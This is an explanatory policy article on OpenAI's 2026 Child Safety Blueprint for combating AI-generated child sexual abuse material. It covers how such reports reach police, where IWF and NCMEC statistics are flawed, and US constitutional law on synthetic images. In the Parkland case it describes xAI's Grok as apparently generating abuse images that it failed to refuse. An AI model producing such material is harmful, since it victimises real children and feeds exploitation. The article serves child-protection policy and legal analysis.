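# OpenAI's Child Safety Blueprint and the work of stopping AI-generated child sexual abuse material

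## What the blueprint proposes and who would carry it out

OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), known as the Child Safety Blueprint, is an eleven-page policy paper on the use of AI in the sexual exploitation of children in the United States. OpenAI released it on 8 April 2026, and Bloomberg Government reported the release the same day in *OpenAI Introduces Policy Blueprint for Child Protection* (2026). The blueprint makes 14 recommendations, some for lawmakers, some for the online companies that report suspected abuse, and the rest for developers of AI systems.

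Child sexual abuse material, or CSAM, consists of images or videos that show the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child. Many statutes and charge sheets still use the older term, child pornography. Prosecutors are moving away from it because "pornography" can imply that the child took part willingly, as a note in the South Carolina Attorney General's Office's *Berkeley County man arrested on Artificial Intelligence-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material charges* (2026) explains.

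AI-generated CSAM comes wholly from a generative model, whether or not anyone can recognise a real child in it. Altered CSAM starts as a real photograph or video that someone edits with AI or ordinary software. The original may be a record of abuse or an innocent picture from a family's social media page. News reports often call both kinds "AI-generated", but the difference can matter in court. According to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences*, federal child pornography statutes cover AI images that depict an identifiable child, while wholly synthetic images that depict no identifiable child fall under a federal obscenity statute.

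OpenAI lists three harms in the blueprint: people can use AI to create synthetic CSAM, to alter existing imagery, and to groom children on a larger scale, across many platforms at once. Grooming means winning a child's trust to abuse the child. The first two harms are growing fast. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds CSAM online and has it removed, found more AI images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

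OpenAI wrote the paper and, in *Introducing the Child Safety Blueprint*, names three organisations whose feedback it incorporated: the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US nonprofit that receives companies' reports of suspected abuse; Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology for child protection; and the Attorney General Alliance, which brings state attorneys general together with industry and charities. The two co-chairs of the Alliance's AI Task Force, Jeff Jackson of North Carolina and Derek Brown of Utah, also gave feedback and contributed to the foreword. OpenAI is an industry co-chair of that task force, so Jackson and Brown already work with the company, and their welcome is not an independent review. NCMEC's president, Michelle DeLaune, said she was encouraged to see companies "reflect on" safer design, but she did not endorse any particular recommendation.

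### From an AI system to a prosecutor

The recommendations are easier to understand after seeing the route a report of abuse takes. *Parkland man accused of creating AI-generated child sexual abuse images* (Batchelor, 2026) describes a Florida case, based on an arrest report by the Broward Sheriff's Office. Detectives allege that a 25-year-old man created 29 sexual abuse images of girls who appeared to be between five and nine years old. They believe he worked from photographs of real children, including some he had close contact with. If they are right, the images are altered CSAM. The account does not include any court findings.

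The route starts at the AI system (the model and the service around it), which either turns a user's words or pictures into an image or refuses. The man had an account on the social network X, whose users have access to xAI's chatbot, Grok. xAI's tip concerned "possession and creation", which suggests that Grok made the images. If so, Grok failed to refuse his requests as it should have. Companies normally forbid such use in their terms. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*, for example, bans exploiting or sexualising anyone under 18. Users also upload CSAM to AI systems. In 2024 Google reported more than 600 instances of apparent CSAM in prompts to its generative AI products, according to the National Association of Attorneys General.

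The provider, the company that runs the service, acts next. Employees of xAI looked at the images, and xAI reported them. Federal law requires US companies, including AI companies, to report suspected CSAM when they become aware of it on their services, as NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* explains. Since the REPORT Act of 2024, they must also report online enticement of children and child sex trafficking. But companies have to report only what they become aware of, and they largely decide for themselves how hard to look. More than 2,000 companies have registered to make reports, but just over 300 made any in 2025. By the end of that year, 78 had opted to receive NCMEC's list of digital fingerprints of known CSAM, which lets a company find copies on its own servers.

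The report goes to the CyberTipline, NCMEC's channel since 1998 for reports of suspected child sexual exploitation. It received 21.3 million reports in 2025, all but about 170,000 of them from companies.

NCMEC is a clearinghouse and cannot arrest anyone. Its staff and software work out where an offence took place, label the files by content and by the child's apparent age, and pass the report to the police agency best able to act. That agency is often abroad, since 77% of reports in 2025 concerned users outside the United States. NCMEC also picks out urgent cases, of which there were more than 53,000 that year. This work depends on what the company includes in its report. In 2025, xAI was one of twelve companies that usually left out the information needed to establish a jurisdiction. NCMEC saw significant improvement from xAI in early 2026, and the Parkland tip, sent on in May, reached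 police who could use it.

Those police were the South Florida Internet Crimes Against Children (ICAC) task force, part of a network of state and local units that investigate CyberTipline reports. The network has 61 task forces made up of nearly 5,500 agencies, according to *Internet Crimes Against Children Task Force Program* from OJJDP, the Justice Department office that supports it. In fiscal year 2024, the task forces helped conduct about 203,000 investigations, which led to more than 12,600 arrests. In 2025, NCMEC traced 1.9 million reports to individual US states. The numbers of investigations and reports don't give a rate, because the periods differ and several reports can concern one person, but they suggest how selective investigators have to be.

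A task force has to identify the person behind an account. In the Parkland case, detectives linked the X account to the suspect and arrested him on 10 July, about two months after the tip. In other cases, the decisive step has been searching a home. Vermont Business Magazine's *Burlington resident arrested for possession of child sexual abuse material* reproduces the state attorney general's statement on a 2025 case that began when OpenAI reported a single uploaded image. Nothing in the statement suggests that AI made the image. Investigators identified the account's owner, who had a previous federal conviction for a similar offence, and say they found numerous other files at his home. The Florida Department of Law Enforcement's *FDLE arrests Apopka man for possession of child sexual abuse material* (2025) describes another tip about an OpenAI user, in which agents say they found videos of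 young girls in bathing suits that the man had filmed at his workplace. A report from an AI company can therefore lead investigators to alleged conduct that has little to do with AI, so the quality of these reports matters even when the image is old or synthetic.

Finally, a prosecutor decides what to charge and takes the case to court. Deputies arrested the Parkland man on five counts of "generated" child sexual abuse material, five of possession and one of compiling child pornography on a computer. The Vermont defendant faces ten felony counts of possession and one of luring, and has pleaded not guilty. In South Carolina, the attorney general's office is prosecuting a man over files of AI-generated CSAM, under a statute that covers any "visual depiction or representation" of a minor in sexually explicit conduct. Each count carries up to ten years in prison.

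These are a handful of cases that officials chose to publicise, so they can't be used to judge how often the route works. State or local authorities brought every one of them, which shows how much the route depends on state law. Every case also began with a company noticing something. The route can't start when someone runs a model on a home computer, because there is no provider to notice.

### The 14 recommendations

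OpenAI sorts its proposals into three "priority areas", which correspond to parts of this route: the law that prosecutors apply, the reports that pass from providers to investigators, and the behaviour of the AI system itself. In the table, a "safe harbor" is a legal rule that protects specified good-faith conduct from liability, and "red-teaming" means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave so that its developer can fix the fault.

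| Group | Recommendation | Who must act | Does it need a new law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State law and federal alignment | 1. Make CSAM statutes explicitly cover AI-generated and altered material | State legislatures | Yes, where the present statute leaves a gap |
| | 2. Make clear that attempts to produce, solicit, upload or distribute CSAM are crimes, including attempts by prompt | State legislatures | Yes, where the law on attempts leaves doubt |
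| | 3. Create a safe harbor for good-faith detection, reporting, preservation of evidence, safety research and red-teaming | State legislatures | Yes |
| | 4. Align federal policy with these aims and protect good-faith red-teaming of image models | Congress and the Justice Department | Largely; the Justice Department could settle part of it through its charging policy |
| Reporting | 5. Send structured reports that cover who, what, where and when | Providers | No |
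| | 6. Use audited AI to find and rank suspicious cases, with human review before a report goes out | Providers | No |
| | 7. Include enough of a conversation to make its meaning clear when reporting enticement or trafficking | Providers | No |
| | 8. Bundle reports by user or incident instead of sending one per file | Providers | No |
| | 9. Add file fingerprints, IP port numbers and device identifiers | Providers | No, but only where existing law permits |
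| Safeguards | 10. Detect prompts and patterns of behaviour that point to attempted exploitation, such as repeated probing | AI developers | No |
| | 11. Refuse prohibited requests, and slow down or escalate users who show exploitative intent | AI developers | No |
| | 12. Have people review high-confidence or high-impact cases | AI developers | No |
| | 13. Label material as confirmed or high-confidence AI, suspected AI, or unknown | Providers | No |
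| | 14. Keep watching for new kinds of misuse and adapt the safeguards | Providers, with trusted partners | No |

Ten of the blueprint's 14 proposals require no new legislation, so any company could start on them now. OpenAI calls them "best practices" and presents better reporting as a way to improve outcomes without waiting for new laws. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes the detection tool and other measures that the company released in November 2026 as building on the blueprint.

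The blueprint is not legally binding on anyone, including OpenAI, and it creates no body to check compliance. OpenAI uses "should" almost throughout, sets no deadlines or numerical targets, and qualifies several recommendations with "where feasible" or "where available". In the foreword, Jackson and Brown say that the strength of any voluntary framework depends on how specific its commitments are.

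The proposals on criminal law depend mostly on the states, and most states had already met the first request. OpenAI cites a count by Enough Abuse, a US group that tracks these statutes, which found that 45 states had enacted laws on AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM by August 2025. More than half of those laws dated from 2024 and 2025. Only five states and the District of Columbia had no explicit provision. For most legislatures, the remaining question is whether their existing law is well drafted. OpenAI names grooming among the three harms, but this part of the paper hardly addresses it. The proposed offences all concern images and other CSAM, and conversations with children come up mainly in the recommendation on reporting enticement.

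Some of the voluntary measures also depend on the legal ones. A developer can test whether its image model will refuse to produce CSAM by prompting it to, but if the model complies, the tester may have committed a crime. Federal law forbids knowingly producing or possessing CSAM and makes no exception for research, as the National Association of Attorneys General points out. A state safe harbor could not remove that federal risk, which is presumably why OpenAI also asks for protection from the Justice Department. The department has done something similar in computer security, where it changed its charging policy to spare good-faith researchers.

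OpenAI says explicitly that nothing in the framework is meant to reduce legal obligations or enforcement powers. Providers would still have to report what they find, and prosecutors would keep all their existing powers. The safe harbor is harder to reconcile with this assurance than the rest of the framework, because its purpose is to narrow liability, including OpenAI's own. The company addresses this by limiting the protection to good-faith safety work and excluding "negligent, reckless, or unlawful conduct". Read literally, the exclusion of unlawful conduct would mean the safe harbor protects very little, since conduct that is already lawful does not need one.

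## Counting AI-generated abuse material

Much of the urgency behind the blueprint comes from statistics that measure different things, though people often quote them interchangeably. IWF counts files that its staff find online, while NCMEC counts reports to its CyberTipline. Neither headline number is a count of children. A single report can contain hundreds of files or none, and a single child can appear in an enormous number of files. Over 20 years, images of one victim have turned up more than 1.4 million times in material sent to NCMEC. A wholly synthetic image may show a child who doesn't exist. A rise in one of these numbers may be due to more abuse, more copying, a wider search or a change in how one company files its reports.

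### Files that IWF finds online

The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) reports 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos for 2025, 14% more than in 2024.

A file usually enters this count through a webpage. The public, police forces, other hotlines and IWF's member companies report pages they suspect of hosting CSAM, and IWF's 17 analysts also search for such pages. If an analyst finds criminal material, IWF works to have it removed. A second team of 14 assessors then examines the individual files. IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* explains that they record the most severe activity in each image and the age and sex of the children. For videos they record only the severity, partly to protect the staff who watch them. Software then creates a digital fingerprint of each file so that nobody has to assess an identical copy.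 But changing one pixel produces a new fingerprint, so lightly edited copies of one picture can enter the data as separate images.

The grades come from British sentencing guidelines. Category A covers penetrative sexual activity, sexual activity with an animal, and sadism. Category B covers non-penetrative sexual activity, and Category C covers other indecent images. UK law treats a realistic AI image like a photograph, so IWF grades it on the same scale. Cartoons, drawings and other non-photographic images come under a separate law, and IWF counts them separately from the total of 8,029. It found 82 AI-generated items of that kind in 2025, down from 581 in 2024.

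Deciding whether AI made an image is the least certain step. In 2024, IWF's analysts recorded an image as AI-generated only if its source or metadata suggested it, according to IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse*. IWF chief executive Kerry Smith writes in *Harm without limits* (2026) that the experts can often recognise AI imagery only because they know the victims and know that the scene never happened. Analysts will therefore tend to count a convincing synthetic image of an unfamiliar child as a photograph, which makes the AI total too low by an unknown amount. The error may be growing, because the glossy look that once gave many AI images away is no longer a reliable sign.

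IWF applies the label to anything made entirely by generative AI or with its help, so the count includes both AI-generated and altered CSAM. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos* reports that the first AI videos its analysts saw, in early 2024, were existing adult films to which someone had added a known victim's face. Fully synthetic videos followed soon after.

Splitting the total into still images and videos changes the picture considerably.

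| Realistic AI material found by IWF | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still images | about 7,050 | 4,586 | 6,310 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | no figure in the October release |
| Images and videos together | 7,063 | 8,029 | – |
| Reports that contained them | 193 | 491 | – |

The 14% rise in files reflects a very large increase in videos, which outweighed a fall of about a third in still images. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* suggests that people who had been making stills may have moved to video as open-source video models became much more widely available in 2025. IWF's analysts say they have seen this shift, but IWF doesn't record it. Reports with realistic AI material rose by 154% (last row), compared with 14% for files, because the average report contained about 37 files in 2024 and only 16 in 2025.

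Some news coverage of the blueprint mistakenly gave the figure of about 8,000 for the first half of 2025. Both the 8,029 files and the 14% increase are for the whole year. IWF's published figures for the first half, which The Japan Times reported at the time, were 210 webpages with AI-generated material, up from 42 a year earlier, and 1,286 videos on those pages, up from two. With the wrong date, the 6,310 images from the first half of 2026 would look like a fall from the same period in 2025.

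The 6,310 images are a steep rise, though sources differ slightly on the 2025 total. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, compares them with 4,512 images in all of 2025. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives 4,586 for that year, which matches its total of 8,029 minus 3,443 videos. The difference of 74 images looks like routine revision, since other IWF totals also shift a little. IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026), published in January, gives 3,440 videos, and the count was 3,443 by March. IWF's combined total for 2024 and 2025 is also 56 lower than the sum of the two annual figures. The increase in images is 40% from the lower 2025 total and 38% from the higher one.

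The choice of base year matters more. There were more images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and the monthly rate was about 2.8 times as high. But 2025 was a low year for stills. Compared with 2024, the monthly rate was about 1.8 times as high. That is still a large increase, but it followed a dip rather than a steady rise.

AI material remains a small part of what IWF handles. In 2025 it made up 1% of the 449,298 criminal images and about 5% of the 63,682 criminal videos. It is more severe on average. Category A accounts for 65% of AI videos, compared with 43% of other videos, and 23% of AI images, compared with 15% of other images. Girls appear in 97% of AI images and 77% of other images. These are percentages of files, and IWF warns that the same child may appear in many files because some people generate large sets of pictures of one child.

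All of these totals also depend on where analysts look. *Infinite violations* (Desmarais, 2026) attributes the 2025 total to "user reports", which leaves out IWF's own searching. In 2023, IWF analysts searched one dark-web forum and found 20,254 AI-generated images posted in a single month, according to The Decoder's *Experts report alarming rise in AI-generated child pornography content*. Twelve specialists spent 87.5 hours assessing the 11,108 most suspicious images and classed nearly 3,000 as criminal. That is almost two-thirds of the number of AI images that IWF's regular work found across the whole internet in 2025. IWF kept the forum study out of its regular figures. With more staff searching such forums, it could presumably report a much larger total even if offenders' behavior did not change. In the summary of its annual report, IWF (2026) asks readers not to treat its findings as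 a measure of global prevalence.

### Reports with a generative AI nexus

NCMEC uses the phrase "generative AI nexus" for any CyberTipline report that involves generative AI, whether a system made an abuse image or had one in its training data. It has counted these reports since January 2023. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025. Because the counts include reports about training data, the more than twentyfold rise from 2024 to 2025 does not measure growth in AI-made images.

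The 2025 breakdown doesn't support that. NCMEC gives minimums for most categories, so they add up to about 1.43 million rather than 1.5 million. The shares in the table are fractions of the 1.43 million.

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 | Share of all | Share without Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of its AI training data | 1.1 million | 77% | – |
| A user who used AI to engage with or alter a CSAM file, with no text prompt included | 145,000 | 10% | 44% |
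| AI involved, but too little information to tell how | 133,000 | 9% | 40% |
| A user who tried to generate CSAM by uploading a file and writing a prompt | 30,000 | 2% | 9% |
| CSAM that other companies found in training data | 12,000 | 0.8% | 4% |
| A user who generated or possessed AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 | 0.5% | 2% |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 | 0.2% | 1% |

NCMEC also publishes a figure of 182,000 reports about people "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI-generated CSAM. This is the sum of three rows in the table (145,000, 30,000 and 7,000). It is the best available number for misuse by individuals, and is about an eighth of the headline total.

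Only 7,000 of the 182,000 reports clearly concern someone who had made or kept AI-generated material. In four out of five, a user uploaded a CSAM file to an AI system and the report included no prompt. Such a report can be very valuable to the police, because the person evidently had the file. But it doesn't show that the system produced a new image, or even what the user asked for. Blocked attempts count the same as successful ones. Another 133,000 reports, two-fifths of those that didn't come from Amazon, can't be categorized.

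NCMEC's count of files is closer to what most people mean by AI-generated abuse material. Between January 2023 and December 2025, its staff categorised more than 158,000 images and videos from CyberTipline reports as AI-generated, while the companies that sent them had marked only about 11,000. NCMEC's number is roughly ten times IWF's total for 2024 and 2025. NCMEC receives what providers find in their users' accounts, while IWF mostly finds what people have put on webpages. Here, too, AI material is a small part of the whole, as companies sent NCMEC 55.7 million images and videos in 2025 alone. Many were duplicates, but staff labelled only 14.6 million files that year, so some AI material may well have gone unmarked.

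### Amazon's million reports

The largest figure in the table misled the public for half a year. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who had interviewed AI companies and NCMEC about AI-generated CSAM, explained how in an email to her contacts at NCMEC. She published the email as *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*.

In July 2025 The New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. The headline said AI-generated images of child sexual abuse were "flooding the internet". Amazon had sent 380,000 of the reports, and the article didn't explain what they contained. Some months later, an NCMEC blog post described an "alarming increase", also without a breakdown. The press release for a Senate bill cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material had proliferated.

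Bloomberg published the explanation on 29 January 2026, in an investigation that Bloomberg Law also ran as *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026). Amazon had been collecting images and videos from the public web to train its AI models. Before training, it compared them with fingerprints of known CSAM, removed every apparent match and reported it to NCMEC. According to Amazon, none of these reports concerned AI-generated material. At least 78% of the AI-related reports in the first half of 2025 were therefore not about AI-generated material.

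That corrected the original story, but not completely. When Pfefferkorn wrote to NCMEC the same day, she described all 380,000 reports as matches with known CSAM of real victims. But an Amazon spokesperson had told Bloomberg that the company deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold", which produced many false positives. NCMEC had learned of this only the week before, and Pfefferkorn discussed it in an update the next day.

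Amazon has since published the full count. It sent 1,098,047 of these reports in 2025. People then reviewed the matches and confirmed 4,376 as CSAM. The other 1,093,671, or 99.6%, were false positives, and Amazon retracted them. The retracted reports made up roughly one in twenty of all the reports the CyberTipline received that year.

Amazon used the same loose threshold to clean its training data and to decide what to report as a suspected crime. A loose threshold is sensible for cleaning data, since a developer loses little by throwing away some innocent pictures, but it is a poor choice for reporting. Human review before a report goes out, which OpenAI recommends in the blueprint, would have caught the problem. Investigators could do little with the few correct reports, which NCMEC told Pfefferkorn had minimal data and did not include the file or its fingerprint. Amazon says it has now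 given NCMEC the web addresses of the confirmed material and improved its detection, and that it will include more information in future reports.

Pfefferkorn put part of the blame on the reporting form, which had a single checkbox for "Generative AI". According to NCMEC's technical documentation, the box means a file is believed to contain AI-generated content, but companies also ticked it for old CSAM in training data, for text prompts, and for known images that users had uploaded to a chatbot. NCMEC had known for at least a year that companies used the box in these different ways. It replied that it was in the early stages of a multi-year project to allow clearer reports, and that even a better form would depend on what companies chose to enter. Both points are fair, but Amazon AI Services' reports had risen from 84 a day in 2024 to more than 2,000 a day, and Pfefferkorn reasonably asked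 whether anyone at NCMEC had called to find out why.

Later figures qualify one of her conclusions. She wrote that reports of AI-generated CSAM were "very low-volume", partly because the head of the CyberTipline had told Bloomberg that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon came in "really, really small volumes". The 7,000 reports of people who made or possessed such material support her conclusion. But NCMEC's breakdown also includes about 330,000 AI-related reports that did not come from Amazon, nearly five times the total from all companies in 2024. Reported misuse of AI services therefore did increase greatly, even though the supposed flood of AI-made images was an error.

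### Children

The number of children harmed is the most important figure and the one with the least evidence. NCMEC has identified more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated CSAM. One of its pages dates them to 2024 and 2025 and another to the period since 2023, so a yearly rate can't be calculated. In many cases the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to the child.

This number is a minimum because it includes only identified children. Dividing the 158,000 files by it would not show how many images each child appears in, because some files show no real person. Others show children whom police identified years ago in records of actual abuse. Offenders now feed those children's pictures into AI tools to create new scenes. This harms the same person again, but a count of victims may not reflect the new harm.

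British data come from children's own reports to Report Remove, a service run by IWF and the helpline Childline that lets under-18s ask for sexual images of themselves to be taken down or blocked. Since 2025 they have been able to say whether they think an image is fake. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) counts 397 reports with suspected fakes in 2025, about a fifth of the 1,894 the service received. There were 420 such reports in the first half of 2026. IWF's analysts confirmed that the imagery met the legal threshold for CSAM in 221 of the 397 reports and 268 of the 420.

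These reports are closer to actual harm than any count of webpages, because a frightened child submitted each one. They are weaker evidence about AI, because analysts confirm that an image is illegal but rely on the child to say whether it is fake, and "faked" also covers ordinary photo editing. The service was also growing quickly overall, with at least 50% more submissions in 2025 than in 2024. The question about fakes was new, and if IWF introduced it partway through 2025, that year's figure covers less than twelve months.

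Both sets of numbers depend on somebody coming forward or an investigator finding the child, so neither can be turned into a rate. Estimating a rate would require asking a representative sample of children whether this has happened to them. The poll that IWF published with its March figures measured public support for regulation, not the number of victims. In March 2026 the polling company Savanta questioned 2,204 British adults online and weighted the answers to match the population. It found that 82% wanted the government to regulate AI systems so that they are safe by design.

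### Increases that survive the corrections

The rise in AI-generated abuse videos is beyond reasonable doubt. The IWF found two in the first half of 2024, 1,286 in the first half of 2025 and more than 2,000 in the second. Closer searching could hardly explain an increase of several hundred times, which also coincided with the release of better video models. Reported attempts to misuse AI services have clearly increased too. Even with Amazon's reports excluded from the 2025 total but kept in the 2024 total, AI-related reports to NCMEC rose almost fivefold. Some of that growth must come from companies that started checking, or started reporting what they were already finding, but nobody has measured how much.

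There is good evidence that the problem of AI-generated still images is worse in 2026 than in 2025, but weaker evidence of any longer trend. Children's reports of faked images also suggest that the problem has worsened, but the numbers are small and go back only to 2025.

None of these sources can be used to work out how much AI-generated CSAM exists, or what share of it offenders make on their own computers. They also can't be used to easily tell whether the blueprint is working. Reports will rise if companies follow OpenAI's advice to look harder for abuse, and fall if they follow its advice to combine all the files from one incident into one report, regardless of whether abuse is increasing or decreasing.

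## Drafting a criminal law that covers synthetic images

OpenAI's first recommendation is that state legislatures explicitly prohibit AI-generated and altered CSAM, and cover possession and production as well as distribution. OpenAI wants definitions that work "without requiring unrealistic proof standards", but the blueprint doesn't specify which standards are unrealistic. The obvious candidate is having to prove that the child in a picture exists. Sarah Vance, the sponsor of an Alaska bill, complained in KTOO's *Alaska House passes bill limiting AI sexual imagery and child social media* (2026) that under current state law "you have to prove the harm of an actual child". If an image may have come from a model, there may be no child to find, and investigators may be unable to confirm that.

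A legislature could remove the requirement that a real child be involved with a one-line amendment, but the statute would then lose most of its constitutional support, because the Supreme Court allowed bans on CSAM on the basis of the harm to real children. The blueprint never mentions the First Amendment, so a drafter who follows it has to work out the constitutional limits separately.

### From Ferber to the PROTECT Act

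The First Amendment covers pictures as well as words, and the government may ban only a few categories of expression outright, including obscenity. To show that a work is obscene under *Miller v. California* (1973), a prosecutor must prove that the average person, applying community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest, that it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and that it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

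In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court made CSAM a separate category of unprotected speech, which states can punish whether or not it is obscene. The ruling reversed a decision by New York's highest court, which had struck down a state law on sexual performances by children partly because the law could reach medical and educational works. The Supreme Court reasoned that the pictures are a permanent record of abuse and hurt the child again whenever they circulate, that selling them gives people a motive to make more, and that they have almost no value as speech. Except for the point about value, these reasons apply only when a real child was involved in making the picture.

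Congress tried to go further in 1996, with a law covering any image that "is, or appears to be, of a minor" in sexually explicit conduct. That included computer-generated images. The government gave four reasons for banning images made without children, and in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) the Supreme Court rejected all of them:

- Offenders could use the images to seduce children. The Court replied that the government can't ban speech fit for adults because a child might get hold of it.
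- The images could encourage paedophiles to commit abuse. The Court saw only a remote connection between the two.
- The images help to sustain the market for real CSAM. The Court found this implausible, since few people would risk prosecution for abusing a child if a computer image would sell as well.
- Real CSAM becomes hard to prosecute when nobody can tell it from the artificial kind. The Court replied that the government may not suppress lawful speech as a means of suppressing unlawful speech.

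The Court did not rule on altered pictures of real children, because nobody had challenged that part of the law, but it said that they "implicate the interests of real children" and are closer to the images in *Ferber*. The federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit pointed to this passage in *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), which LAW.co reproduces in full.

Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which rewrote the definition of child pornography and created a new obscenity offence. The North Dakota Legislative Council's *Artificial Intelligence Impacts on Children* (2026) summarises the three branches of the definition in 18 U.S.C. § 2256(8). An image qualifies if a real minor took part in its production, if it is a computer-generated image indistinguishable from a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct, or if someone created or modified it so that an identifiable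 minor appears to be engaging in such conduct.

A defence limits the word "indistinguishable", which otherwise seems to cover any convincing AI image. A defendant can avoid conviction by showing that the maker used no actual minor, as the National Association of Attorneys General explains. The defence is not available for modified pictures of an identifiable child. The burden of proof is on the defendant, which helps prosecutors when an image's origin is unknown, but someone who still has the model and the prompts could presumably meet that burden fairly easily. The Protecting Our Children in an AI World Act, a House bill that was still in committee in July 2026, would abolish the defence. The Supreme Court has not ruled on this branch of the definition. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), it upheld a different part of the PROTECT Act, on offering and requesting such material.

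The new obscenity offence, section 1466A, covers "a visual depiction of any kind" that is obscene and shows a minor in sexually explicit conduct, and it states that the minor need not exist. Counsel Stack's *United States v. Eddie Seaton* reproduces a 2025 appeal by a man convicted by a jury of receiving obscene anime images. He argued that the images showed no real children. The Eighth Circuit rejected his argument because the First Amendment doesn't protect obscene images of children, real or fictional.

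But obscenity law is weaker than CSAM law inside the home. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state can't punish mere possession of obscene material in a private home. It refused to extend that protection to CSAM in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), because Ohio was trying to protect victims and destroy a market, not to control what a man thinks. A wholly synthetic obscene image doesn't fit either case neatly, because it depicts a child, as the photographs in *Osborne* did, but has no victim in the sense the Court had in mind.

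### The possession charge in United States v. Anderegg

The first federal appeals ruling on AI images in this gap came from a Wisconsin case. In October 2023, Meta reported an Instagram user who had apparently sent AI-generated sexual images of children to a minor, and police traced the account to a software engineer. Prosecutors allege that he made hundreds of photorealistic images on his laptop with the image model Stable Diffusion. They concede that none of the charged images shows an actual child. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene depictions of minors, and with transferring such material to a child under 16.

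In February 2025 the district court dismissed the possession charge and kept the other three. The government appealed, and on 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit affirmed the dismissal.

The government argued that *Stanley* did not apply because the laptop and the software had moved in interstate commerce, which Congress can regulate. The judges replied that the charge still punished possession at home, and that Stanley's film reels had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The government also argued that *Stanley* protects only obscene material about adults. The judges replied that the decision had depended on where the films were, not on what they showed.

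The remaining question was whether the state's interest in protecting children could justify an exception, as it had in *Osborne*. The government argued that offenders may use synthetic images for grooming, that the images normalise abuse, that a ban would shrink the market for real CSAM, and that investigators can no longer tell real images from artificial ones. Essentially the same arguments had failed in 2002. The judges had misgivings about applying the 2002 decision to current technology, but said that only the Supreme Court could change it.

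The judges also noted that in 2002 the Supreme Court had left room for proof of "a significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and child abuse, but the government offered no new evidence of one. They looked at some of the research themselves and found it inconclusive. A 2021 study by the US Sentencing Commission found that 43.9% of people sentenced for possession under federal child pornography law had engaged in "aggravating conduct" before or alongside that offence. But the study covers people who had already been caught, and can't show whether the images led to the conduct. According to the Commission's 2012 report, most research suggested that viewing child pornography does not by itself cause people to commit sex offences.

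The ruling binds only federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and it concerns only possession at home of obscene images that show no real child. The charges of producing, distributing and transferring the images remain. The district court had refused to extend *Stanley* to production, and the appeals court did not have to consider the question. The practical damage for prosecutors is limited because someone with synthetic images at home has usually either made them or received them from someone else, and there is no constitutional right to receive obscene material. Prosecutors lose most when they can prove that a person had the files but not how the files got there.

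Even possession loses its protection outside the home. In *United States v. Yener*, which the National Association of Attorneys General also describes, a man facing separate terrorism-related charges asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a possession count on the same grounds. In January 2026, the judge followed the Wisconsin district court's reasoning but refused to dismiss the count, because the man had been carrying one phone at a diner and kept other material in a storage unit. On this view, a person can lawfully keep an obscene synthetic image on a phone at home but commits a federal crime by taking the phone elsewhere, because the right depends on the privacy of the home.

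The blueprint came out between the two *Anderegg* rulings. It recommends that states ban "possession" of AI-generated CSAM and doesn't account for either ruling. State courts don't have to follow the Seventh Circuit, but the Supreme Court's decisions in *Stanley* and *Free Speech Coalition* bind every state.

### Four ways to define the offence

A legislature can define the prohibited image by whether it shows a real child, how realistic it is, whether it is obscene, or what it depicts. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, most states with new laws combine a test of the image's appearance with a description of how it was made, such as "digital, computer generated, or other means". The description of the method rarely causes problems, but the test of appearance determines which images the law covers and how likely it is to survive a legal challenge.

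A law based on an identifiable real child requires proof that the picture shows a particular person whom others can recognise. This is the safest choice constitutionally. The North Dakota memo cites decisions from the Second, Sixth and Eighth Circuits that treat altered pictures as child pornography if an identifiable child may suffer actual harm. However, such a law does not cover wholly synthetic images. Nobody knows, either, how courts will treat a generated face that happens to resemble a real person, which may occur because models learn from pictures of real people.

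North Carolina amended its law in 2024 to cover images made or modified with AI. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, the statute applies only if a reasonable person would believe the image shows an identifiable individual. The UNC School of Government notes that courts upheld the state's older law because the images depicted actual minors, so this limit keeps the amended law close to what courts have already upheld.

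Alabama's law requires the image to be "virtually indistinguishable" from an actual minor, meaning that a reasonable person would conclude that it shows an actual individual under 18. The National Association of Attorneys General calls the Alabama and North Carolina tests substantively similar, but they differ on the images that matter most here. A photorealistic picture that convinces viewers they are seeing a real child, but not one they can identify, would meet Alabama's test and probably fail North Carolina's.

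Alabama's wording comes closest to what OpenAI seems to want. The jury looks at the image, and no expert has to establish whether a camera or a model produced it. But the wording relies on resemblance, an argument the Supreme Court rejected in 2002. "Indistinguishable" is narrower than "appears to be" and excludes cartoons and crude renderings, but the Court's main objection was that the images involved no child, and narrower wording does not change that. A defendant therefore has a strong case that the Constitution protects a photorealistic image that shows nobody real and is not obscene.

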